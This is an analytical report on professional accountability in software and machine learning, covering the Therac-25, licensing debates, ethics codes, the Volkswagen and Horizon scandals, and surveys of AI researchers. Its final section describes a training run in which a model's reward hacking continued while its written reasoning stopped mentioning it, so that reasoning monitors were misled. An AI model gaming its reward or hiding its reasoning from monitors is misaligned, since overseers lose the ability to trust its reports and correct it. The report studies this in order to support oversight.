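One barrier is the problem of many hands. In software, the hands include other companies whose programs the product relies on and the makers of the hardware it runs on, which may itself be faulty.

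Another reason is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard. If every large program has them, a fatal bug can look like bad luck. But once tools that catch a certain kind of error are in common use, leaving that error in a program starts to look like negligence.

People also blame the computer, especially when it has taken over a task that a person used to be responsible for. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the death but has no intentions.

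The last barrier is that software companies claim property rights in their programs but disclaim responsibility for what the programs do, in terms that customers click through. The European Union has started to remove this barrier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states are due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A company, though not its engineers, may therefore owe compensation for a defect even if it wasn't careless.

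Many people also work on a bridge, so not all of these barriers are unique to software. Cooper and colleagues think the barriers come from the way the industry makes and sells software, and from the mystique around computers. This suggests that people could remove them.

### How the Therac-25 overdosed six people

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that mainly built nuclear reactors, began selling the Therac-25 in late 1982. Hospitals installed eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

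The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did, with a metal target and a cone-shaped filter between the beam and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

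The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that guarded against this whatever the computer did. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25, because the software could do the checking. One programmer had written that software over several years, with very little documentation. He adapted code from the Therac-6, an older machine that produced only X-rays, and AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the Therac-20 routines.

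AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis. It still put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

In March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she wanted "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return a few times to skip through the other entries. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could fail to detect a correction made during that time. The screen showed that the beam was ready, so she turned it on.

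The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals didn't explain. It also displayed a dose of 6 units of radiation instead of 202. Since the machine often paused for trivial reasons, the operator pressed the key to continue, as usual. She couldn't see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up when the beam came on again. He died five months later. Simulations after the accident suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the 180 his doctors had prescribed.

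Three weeks after that accident, the same thing happened to another patient, who died within a month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator repeated what she had done until they could produce the error at will, and found that it depended on typing quickly. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce it until Hager told them this.

The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using it. A physicist traced the problem to the unusual ways the students edited the screen. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so for years the bug had been only a nuisance.

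By the time of the Tyler accidents, AECL had already had several warnings:

| Accident | How AECL responded |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Suspected a faulty switch, though it couldn't reproduce the fault, and reported a 100,000-fold improvement in safety after changing the design |
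| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Wrote that the machine couldn't have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Confirmed the software error after Hager explained how to reproduce it |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | Found a different software error |

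The Yakima staff had suspected the machine in the first case there, but the claimed improvement in safety helped persuade them that they were wrong. A hospital with a single injured patient had little chance of seeing a pattern. AECL heard from all the hospitals but had no proper procedure for following up on their reports.

### Why Leveson and Turner didn't blame the programmer

Leveson and Turner could learn nothing about the programmer's background. He left AECL in 1986, and none of the employees who testified in one lawsuit could describe his education or experience. This is alarming because patients' lives depended on his code.

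They still thought it was a mistake to look no further than his error. If a software error was *the* cause, the only remedies would be perfect software or no software, and they considered both too pessimistic. There would always be another bug, as the second Yakima accident confirmed. They pointed instead to the missing interlocks, neglected reports, poor software practices and unrealistic risk estimates.

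Leveson and Turner also argued that safety belongs to the whole system in which software runs, not to the software alone. AECL had reused code that seemed to have a good record, but part of that record was due to hardware that AECL left out of the new machine. Whoever wrote a routine for the older machines may have had no reason to think that a life would ever depend on it. Whoever chose to reuse the code was the one who needed to ask whether lives would now depend on it.

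We can still assign blame when an accident has many contributing factors, although a long list of them can become a way to avoid doing so. Several months after the accident at Hamilton, AECL told Yakima that there had been no similar cases. The company was responsible for that statement, which is no less serious because the interlocks were also missing.

### The licence that hardly anyone wanted

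Leveson and Turner predicted that more accidents like these would make certification of software engineers inevitable. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license them. Its engineering board asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, for help with the exams. The societies had been working together since 1993 to define software engineering as a profession.

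In May 1999 the ACM's council declared licensing premature and said it wouldn't solve the problems of software quality. In June 2000 it withdrew from the societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too closely tied to promoting licences, according to the ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM. The ACM also set up a task force on safety-critical software, with Leveson as one of its two chairs and Nissenbaum as a member. Both were among the people who had written most forcefully about unaccountable software, but the task force unanimously rejected licensing, the standard remedy.

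Some of the ACM's reasons for opposing licensing, set out in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM), were about the existing licensing system. Every candidate had to pass an eight-hour exam that included fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few computer scientists study. The exams took about three years to update, and they had to be multiple choice because candidates had challenged subjective marking in court. A state could fix at least the mismatch in subjects by writing a different exam.

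The task force also asked which of the designers, coders, testers and project managers would need a licence. This objection is weaker than it looks, because civil engineering requires a licence only for whoever seals the plans.

The lack of agreed standards was a much better reason. *Not Now, Not Like This*, which gives the council's case in *Communications of the ACM*, says, "We do not have building codes for programs." The Missouri board could judge the Hyatt connections against a building code, but there was no similar code for the Therac-25's program. The council worried that a licence would lead the public to believe that somebody knew how to guarantee safe software.

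Licensing would also have missed nearly everyone who wrote dangerous software. The Texas scheme covered consultants but not the employees of companies that made safety-critical systems, so AECL's programmer would have been exempt.

The task force's legal argument was more self-interested. American courts had refused to hear malpractice suits against software engineers because they weren't a licensed profession. With a licence, they could be sued and would probably need insurance, which cost as much as $50,000 a year in some professions. Juries and insurers might then decide what counted as good engineering. That is a real concern, but licensing could also have let people injured by careless programming sue for malpractice. Some council members suspected the licensing bodies of wanting the fees, but programmers may also have opposed licensing to avoid liability.

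Supporters of licensing carried on without the ACM. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the Texas board and two IEEE bodies developed a national exam, first held in 2013. By early 2018, 81 candidates had taken it in five annual sittings, according to NCEES, the council that runs the American engineering exams. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that the April 2017 sitting had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES last held the software engineering exam in April 2019.

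We can't learn much from these numbers about whether a compulsory licence would have made software safer, because hardly any employer or state required this one. An official at NCEES said it was difficult to get people to take an exam if their state boards weren't regulating the profession. IEEE-USA InSight adds that many competent software engineers weren't prepared for the general engineering exam they had to pass first. They would have had to study thermodynamics for a credential that most of them didn't need for their work.

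### What the codes ask for

While the societies were disagreeing about licences, they agreed on a code of ethics. *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, published in Communications of the ACM in 1999, includes the full text. The code puts the public interest ahead of the interests of clients and employers. Under it, engineers should approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests, and should tell the appropriate people about any danger they reasonably believe it poses. They should raise serious violations of the code with the people involved, or report them to the authorities if that clearly won't work.

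These duties mostly apply once an engineer has noticed something. Clause 8.04 comes closest to a duty to inquire. Under it, engineers should try to improve their understanding of the software they work on and "the environment in which they will be used". That would have been useful advice to AECL's programmer. It is less clear how someone who speeds up the training code for a general-purpose model should follow it, since the environment is then nearly the whole economy.

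The code also gives managers duties, which makes it fairer to the people below them. Managers must tell engineers about standards before holding them to those standards. They must not ask an engineer to violate the code or punish anyone for raising an ethical concern.

The ACM's general code, rewritten in 2018, goes further on machine learning. Under the code, members should evaluate systems thoroughly, including their possible risks, and take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. Read literally, this would rule out releasing a frontier model without reassessing its risks afterwards.

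Under Principle 3.7, computing professionals in leadership roles should "take special care of systems that become integrated into the infrastructure of society", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. The code defines leaders broadly enough to include people with influence but no formal title, so the principle could apply to a respected senior engineer. It isn't a duty for every member, and it probably doesn't apply to the hospital data scientist. Leaders should monitor how widely people use the system, because their responsibilities grow as it spreads, and ensure that standards of care are developed where none exist.

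The IEEE, the engineering society that includes the IEEE Computer Society, has a shorter code for all its members. They must put public safety first and promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. They should also help people understand what new technologies, including intelligent systems, can do and how they may affect society.

The penalties are mild. The ACM's range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, with bans on attending conferences or publishing in between. The IEEE can censure, suspend or expel members. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the ACM expelled a professor of computer engineering in June 2021 for repeated violations. Losing access to conferences and journals may matter a great deal to a researcher, but a programmer who has never joined the ACM loses nothing. The society has only about 100,000 members, while the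 world has tens of millions of software developers.

Ethics complaints to the ACM normally have to arrive within 180 days of the violation, though the chair of its ethics committee can accept later ones. That deadline suits plagiarism disputes better than harmful software, which may not hurt anyone until years after its release. AECL had been selling the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, for more than two years before the machine's first known overdose.

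Even members may take little notice of a code of ethics. In an experiment published in 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues told software developers to consider the ACM's code and detected no effect on their decisions.

### The engineer who went to prison

Software engineers can still be held responsible despite the weakness of these codes, because the criminal law applies to everyone. James Liang, for example, was convicted under it.

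Liang worked on diesel engines at Volkswagen in Germany. In his guilty plea, he admitted that in 2006 he and his colleagues had realised they couldn't build an engine that would both meet American pollution limits and sell. So they used software that recognised when a car was being officially tested and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

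In August 2017 a judge in Detroit sentenced Liang to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000. Prosecutors had asked for a little less prison time and a far smaller fine, partly because he had cooperated. His lawyers said he was not a mastermind and had acted out of misguided loyalty to his employer. He was imprisoned despite this argument and the involvement of many others.

The law has punished managers as well as junior people. Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager who had lied to American regulators, was sentenced to seven years in prison. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers, two of whom received prison terms. Volkswagen's American chief executive had told Congress in 2015 that "a couple of software engineers" were responsible, which now looks clearly wrong. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, the company's former chief executive, opened in September 2024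 but stopped within weeks because of his health. He denies wrongdoing.

Liang's case is only partly relevant to ordinary practitioners, because he knew what the software was for and prosecutors could prove it. Somebody who wrote a harmless-looking routine to read the steering wheel angle, without knowing that the software would use it to detect a test, would have committed no crime. Most frontier risk involves people who are similarly unaware or who are careless, and criminal fraud charges don't apply to them.

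### The people convicted by an accounting system

In the Post Office scandal, the courts punished the wrong people. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches across Britain. Faults in Horizon made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches liable for these shortfalls, and hundreds were wrongfully convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. One of them, Seema Misra, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010.

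Like the hospital in Yakima, subpostmasters who called for help often heard that nobody else was having trouble. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024.

The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that people at the Post Office, including some senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could produce false shortfalls. The Post Office nevertheless maintained the fiction that the data was always accurate. The report says that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. This volume covers the human cost and compensation, and leaves blame to a later volume. According to headlines collected in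 NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, police were focusing on fifteen suspects at the start of December 2026, with possible offences including perjury.

Gareth Jenkins, an engineer at Fujitsu, gave evidence about Horizon in Misra's trial and other prosecutions. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Jenkins told the inquiry that he hadn't understood what the law required of an expert witness. Whatever the police decide, the system shouldn't have depended on an engineer working out his legal duties for himself.

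Nissenbaum worried that people would excuse each other by blaming the computer, but with Horizon, institutions trusted the computer and blamed people. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, though any experienced programmer could have told them that a system of this size would have bugs. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence needed to challenge that presumption.

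BCS, formerly the British Computer Society, asked the government to change this presumption so that organisations relying on computer evidence would have to show that it was reliable. The government opened a consultation on the subject in January 2025. BCS also asked for better protection for whistleblowers, and for everyone in a high-stakes technology job, particularly in AI, to be a registered professional who meets independent standards of competence and ethics.

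Registration might have given an uneasy engineer at Fujitsu some support from outside the company. But the scandal also involved many lawyers, who already had licences, codes and a regulator with real powers, and the prosecutions still continued for years.

### What carries over to machine learning

Most of the conditions that kept software engineers unlicensed also exist in machine learning. The work still has no equivalent of a building code, the methods change too quickly for an exam board to keep up, and most practitioners work for the company that sells the product. Reuse has become even more common. Cooper and colleagues point out that a model's components may include another model, itself built by many people. They regard tracing a harm through such a chain as a technical problem that people can work on.

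The excuse about bugs has become more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it misses somebody's cancer, the developers can say they expected it to be wrong 6% of the time, and they may be right. No one deserves blame for that mistake merely because it happened. But somebody decided that 94% was good enough, and somebody should be checking whether the figure still holds in the clinic. It makes more sense to hold those people accountable for their decisions than to look for whoever caused the individual error.

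Machine learning also differs from ordinary software in what practitioners can know. Once Hager had found the right sequence of keys, AECL's engineers could look for the faulty lines of code and correct them. When a large model behaves dangerously, there may be no faulty line to find, because the behaviour came from the training data and billions of adjusted weights, not from instructions someone wrote. Under the 1999 code, engineers should try to fully understand the specifications for their software, but nobody has a full specification for a model that can attempt almost any task.

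Frontier AI is easier to regulate than software in one respect. Software companies are everywhere, but only a few companies can build a frontier model, so a government can at least find them. This doesn't help with the far larger number of people who adapt open-weight models.

Interlocks may be harder to reproduce. The Therac-20's circuits protected patients from a bug nobody knew about because they worked independently of the program. An AI company can do something similar by limiting what a model can access or by requiring a person to approve its actions. It can also add a filter to block dangerous outputs, but the filter is often another machine learning model. If both models were trained on similar data, the same unusual request may cause both to fail, just as one power fault could silence both the pump's speaker and its backup buzzer.

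## What do practitioners know and believe about frontier risk?

How much an employer or university needs to teach practitioners about frontier risk depends on what practitioners already know. Nobody seems to have surveyed ordinary practitioners about this. Existing surveys mostly cover researchers who publish papers, and their results suggest very different levels of worry among those researchers.

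### Hearing of AI safety and knowing its vocabulary

Most AI researchers had heard of AI safety years before ChatGPT. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of it (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Only 3% were hearing of AI safety for the first time, while 15% said they were very familiar with it, meaning they had worked on it. Sixty-eight percent thought it should have a higher priority.

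The definition was broad, though. It included making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so someone who had spent years helping image classifiers handle blurry photographs could fairly have claimed to know the subject.

Far fewer researchers know specific ideas from AI safety. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies (about 10%). Most of the people contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the two conferences in the 2019 survey. The rest included about 100 PhD students, some LinkedIn contacts and researchers from an AI safety fellowship. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

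One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. For example, an agent that has to keep a website online and an agent that has to book flights both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because neither can do its task once it is off. This idea is one of the main arguments for taking loss of control seriously.

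In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) and 33% for the alignment problem (the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably). Field's abstract overstates the gap by saying that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. That leaves about 16% who knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it.

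People who didn't know the terms didn't necessarily dismiss the risk. About 77% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, since someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still think it deserves concern. The 77% is therefore a poor measure of how worried respondents were, especially since agreeing that researchers should be concerned doesn't commit anyone to doing anything.

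### What worries researchers most

In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, with up to three per answer. The most common categories were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). About 3% named existential risk.

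Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "our survey suggests not". This goes too far, because the survey asked only for people's biggest worry, and researchers can be concerned about existential risk while worrying more about something else.

The 3% also leaves out some closely related answers. Another 4% named alignment and control, and 2% named advanced AI, though some answers may be in more than one category. Frontier risk also includes misuse, so some of the answers about malicious use should count. Karanam notes that few respondents specified what kind of misuse they meant, so it is hard to tell how many. Somebody worried about fake product reviews and somebody worried about engineered viruses could both have written "malicious use".

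Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which all arise after a model leaves the laboratory. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence that researchers feel responsible for their research but expect society to take responsibility for how people use it. But two-thirds of the respondents thought that whoever creates an AI system should be accountable for its effects.

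These views are compatible, since a researcher can think criminals are the main danger and still expect developers to make crime harder. Some respondents may have taken "creators" to mean chief executives or whole companies, so we can't conclude that two-thirds of researchers accept responsibility for the effects of their own work.

### Why surveys about probabilities sound more alarming

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, which are the source of headlines about a 5% chance of human extinction. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published in six leading conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question,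 chosen at random: a general one, one limited to cases in which people couldn't control AI, and one limited to the next 100 years.

The table compares this survey with the UCL one.

| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| People invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Respondents | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | 15% | 7.6% began it; 4% are in the final data |
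| Payment | $50 | None |
| What they asked for | The probability of extinction or similar | The respondent's biggest worry |
| Main result | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the version | 3% named existential risk |

The two results are compatible. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks a flood of misinformation is almost certain might well name misinformation as their biggest worry. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. Both surveys therefore suggest that more researchers worry about misinformation than about extinction, although many take extinction seriously too.

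Researchers can also express serious concern without giving a probability. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 people who had published at computational linguistics conferences. In that survey, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

There is little reason to trust the probabilities themselves. The median answer was 10% when the question specified losing control of AI and 5% when it asked about extinction from AI in general, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, but they were assigned at random, so the groups should have been similar. The word "control" may have brought a vivid scenario to mind.

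### The argument over method

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could predict the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Other critics think the AI Impacts questions push people towards alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He complained that many were written from the "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that a machine better than humans at every task would eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how extinction would happen. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* adds that some of AI Impacts' funders are known for worrying about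 existential risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients wouldn't have known the survey asked about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest after starting. Grace also thinks the group had little reason to please its funders, because money for such work has been easy to find. That isn't very reassuring, since people can share their funders' assumptions without trying to please them.

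Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The figure is therefore unlikely to come from worried people being more willing to answer.

However, people who have barely thought about a question may say 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". In another study, members of the public gave estimates of AI extinction risk almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that this effect has appeared only once. It would also be odd if the many AI researchers who answered 10% or more had meant a tiny fraction of a per cent.

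AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey in turn for its lower response rate and for not reporting any attempt to measure whether respondents differed from non-respondents. This seems fair. AI Impacts did more to find a representative sample, though the UCL question is better for learning what researchers are thinking about. Neither survey can establish how likely a disaster is. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" when it published its defence.

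### Whom the specialists hold responsible

A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries about who should deal with it. It used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the other members' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The panel completed three rounds of online surveys from September to November 2025. Most ordinary practitioners wouldn't have qualified for it, because members needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a regulator, or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance.

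The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks they considered at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. They put every risk above 5% even if practical, cost-effective safeguards were adopted. These figures aren't comparable with estimates of extinction risk. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion or similar damage to something like democracy, and a loss of $100 billion is far more likely than human extinction.

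Self-selection may also have raised the estimates. Of the 826 people whom Saeri and colleagues invited directly or through other participants, 163 (20%) took part. Other participants came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, which were probably the ones they worried about most. Self-selected audiences can be very unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard gave a median of about 50% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, compared with 5% among the researchers in that survey. The adapted wording and the later date may explain some of that gap.

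The panel assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. On a five-point scale, both groups received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Users and members of the public mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable. One expert argued that they lack the power to reduce the risks, so making them responsible would misplace accountability.

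The experts weren't asked to consider individual employees. Their ratings also combined who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm, and an engineer may rank high on one of these and low on another. She may be the only person who understands a faulty filter but have no authority to delay a release. A developer that accepts the panel's verdict could respond by training its whole staff or by appointing a single overseer.

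### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. If Field is right, teaching people the arguments might make them more careful.

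But the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The 15% who knew about scalable oversight and trusted the off switch were about four people.

A handful of safety researchers may also account for much of the pattern. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 on a scale where 5 means strong agreement, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They also know the vocabulary of their own field, so including a few of them in a small sample could produce a weak correlation even if the vocabulary made no difference to anyone else's views.

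Concern may also lead to knowledge, since people who worry about AI read about it and pick up the terms. Or both may depend on something else, such as whether a person expects very capable AI to exist. Someone who doesn't expect such systems has little reason to worry about them or learn the vocabulary. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

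The AI Impacts results also count against Field's explanation that unfamiliarity causes low concern, because respondents who had hardly thought about the subject did not give a lower median than everyone else. People who know the arguments well disagree widely, too. Field cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who has put it below 1%.

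Field tested the explanation more directly by randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and they reacted similarly even to very different texts.

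Field takes this as a sign that people's views are firmly settled. That may be true, but only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading for under five minutes is also very little education, and experiments with proper courses would better show what teaching can do.

### Knowing the words and understanding the work

A person can understand an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training examples, and most people who train models use some version of it. Similarly, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. Since 63% hardly knew that term, at least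 14% must have accepted much of the idea without being familiar with its name.

Practitioners can also know the vocabulary and still miss the risks in their own work. An engineer could define instrumental convergence perfectly without realising that the filter she maintains is meant to remove instructions for making weapons. The published results from these surveys don't show whether respondents knew what would happen if their part of a system failed, or whom they would tell. These questions matter more for an ordinary practitioner's duty than the probability of extinction does, and a company could ask its staff both in an afternoon.

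### Who is missing

About 77% of the UCL respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and two-thirds of Field's respondents were academics. Field's industry group seems to have had only 14 people, judging by the published percentages and averages. They were the most likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but also the least likely to think that safety work wastes time. With so few people, either result could be due to chance.

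Zhang and colleagues found that people in industry were less likely to respond, and warned that their sample might underrepresent those who work on products. All the large surveys recruited people through the papers they had published. A hospital data scientist who fine-tunes models but never publishes would almost certainly not have been invited, nor would most of the people who clean data or maintain the chips.

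In the UCL results, company researchers were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, but according to Karanam, about the same proportion of each group named existential risk as their main worry.

More recent evidence about people in industry concerns other risks. The review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (August 2026) finds that newer studies increasingly report awareness of issues such as fairness and transparency, even among staff with no formal responsibility for them. Awareness was consistently higher in Europe, where practitioners often mentioned EU regulations, which suggests that rules can teach people what to look for. But many of these findings rely on what practitioners say they know, and someone who can check a model for bias may know nothing about loss of control.

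The newest data on frontier risk comes from specialists. In 2026, after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* consulted experts and skilled forecasters, but not ordinary engineers. AI company staff also signed an open letter that year, though we can't infer from it what the people who didn't sign believe.

Most surveys of researchers are from 2024 or earlier, and it is hard to guess how opinions have changed since. Researchers can evidently change their minds about how fast AI is advancing without becoming more worried about where it will lead. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016.

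## How does narrow work bear on frontier risk, and what does each role need to know?

A practitioner who has never heard of instrumental convergence might still be the first to notice that something has gone wrong, if they know what to look for. Three cases from 2026 give some idea of what that is. They involved a penalty in training, a filter on training data, and a set of tests connected to the internet. None caused a disaster, but each shows how a bounded technical task can lead to the kind of harm that worries people about frontier AI.

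### Where a harm can start

Different people often carry out different steps in building a model, and Cooper and colleagues point out that the steps tend to repeat. Developers train many versions with different settings and keep the one that scores best on a measure they chose, such as average accuracy. If no version is good enough, they change something and repeat the steps.

A harm can start at any of these steps or build up over several. Suppose a bank's team trains ten versions of a fraud detector and keeps the most accurate. The training data included few customers who had recently moved to the country, so all ten versions judge them poorly, and the version the team keeps happens to be the worst at it. Average accuracy doesn't show this because these customers are so few. Whoever chose the data and whoever chose the measure both contributed, though neither did anything unusual.

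Cooper and colleagues also borrow the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which people are accountable when they have to explain themselves to somebody who can question and judge them. Applying it requires settling who answers, for what, to whom and under what circumstances. In machine learning, it is often hardest to settle whom people answer to, because they may not know who works on the next step, let alone who will use the result.

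### A penalty that covered the wrong text

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this text, mostly with automated monitors, to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change it just enough to pass the tests and leave the bug in place.

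Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%. According to Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, this figure is the drop in how often hacking-related words appeared. The report also found that, over the same run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

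Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent. If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent, so silent hacking roughly quadrupled. Anyone watching only the words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

This was a small run outside any production model, so it harmed nobody. In a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from scoring, the hacking-related words stayed at about the same level, which is good evidence that the penalty made them disappear in this one. The comparison is weaker evidence about the 26%, since models often learn to cheat more as training goes on, with or without such a penalty.

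The training engineer who set up the scoring had the role that mattered here. The reasoning was penalised by accident, but the engineer could have checked which text the penalty applied to, and on any view that check is part of the job. The engineer also needed to know that colleagues read this text to look for cheating. That reading is somebody else's job, so a person could work on scoring for years without learning about it, and to that person a 61% fall looks like a success.

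In a larger model, the error in the scoring script could have contributed to loss of control. If monitors rely on written reasoning to detect a model that is acting against its instructions, and training has made that reasoning less informative, people may release the model based on evidence that is no longer reliable.

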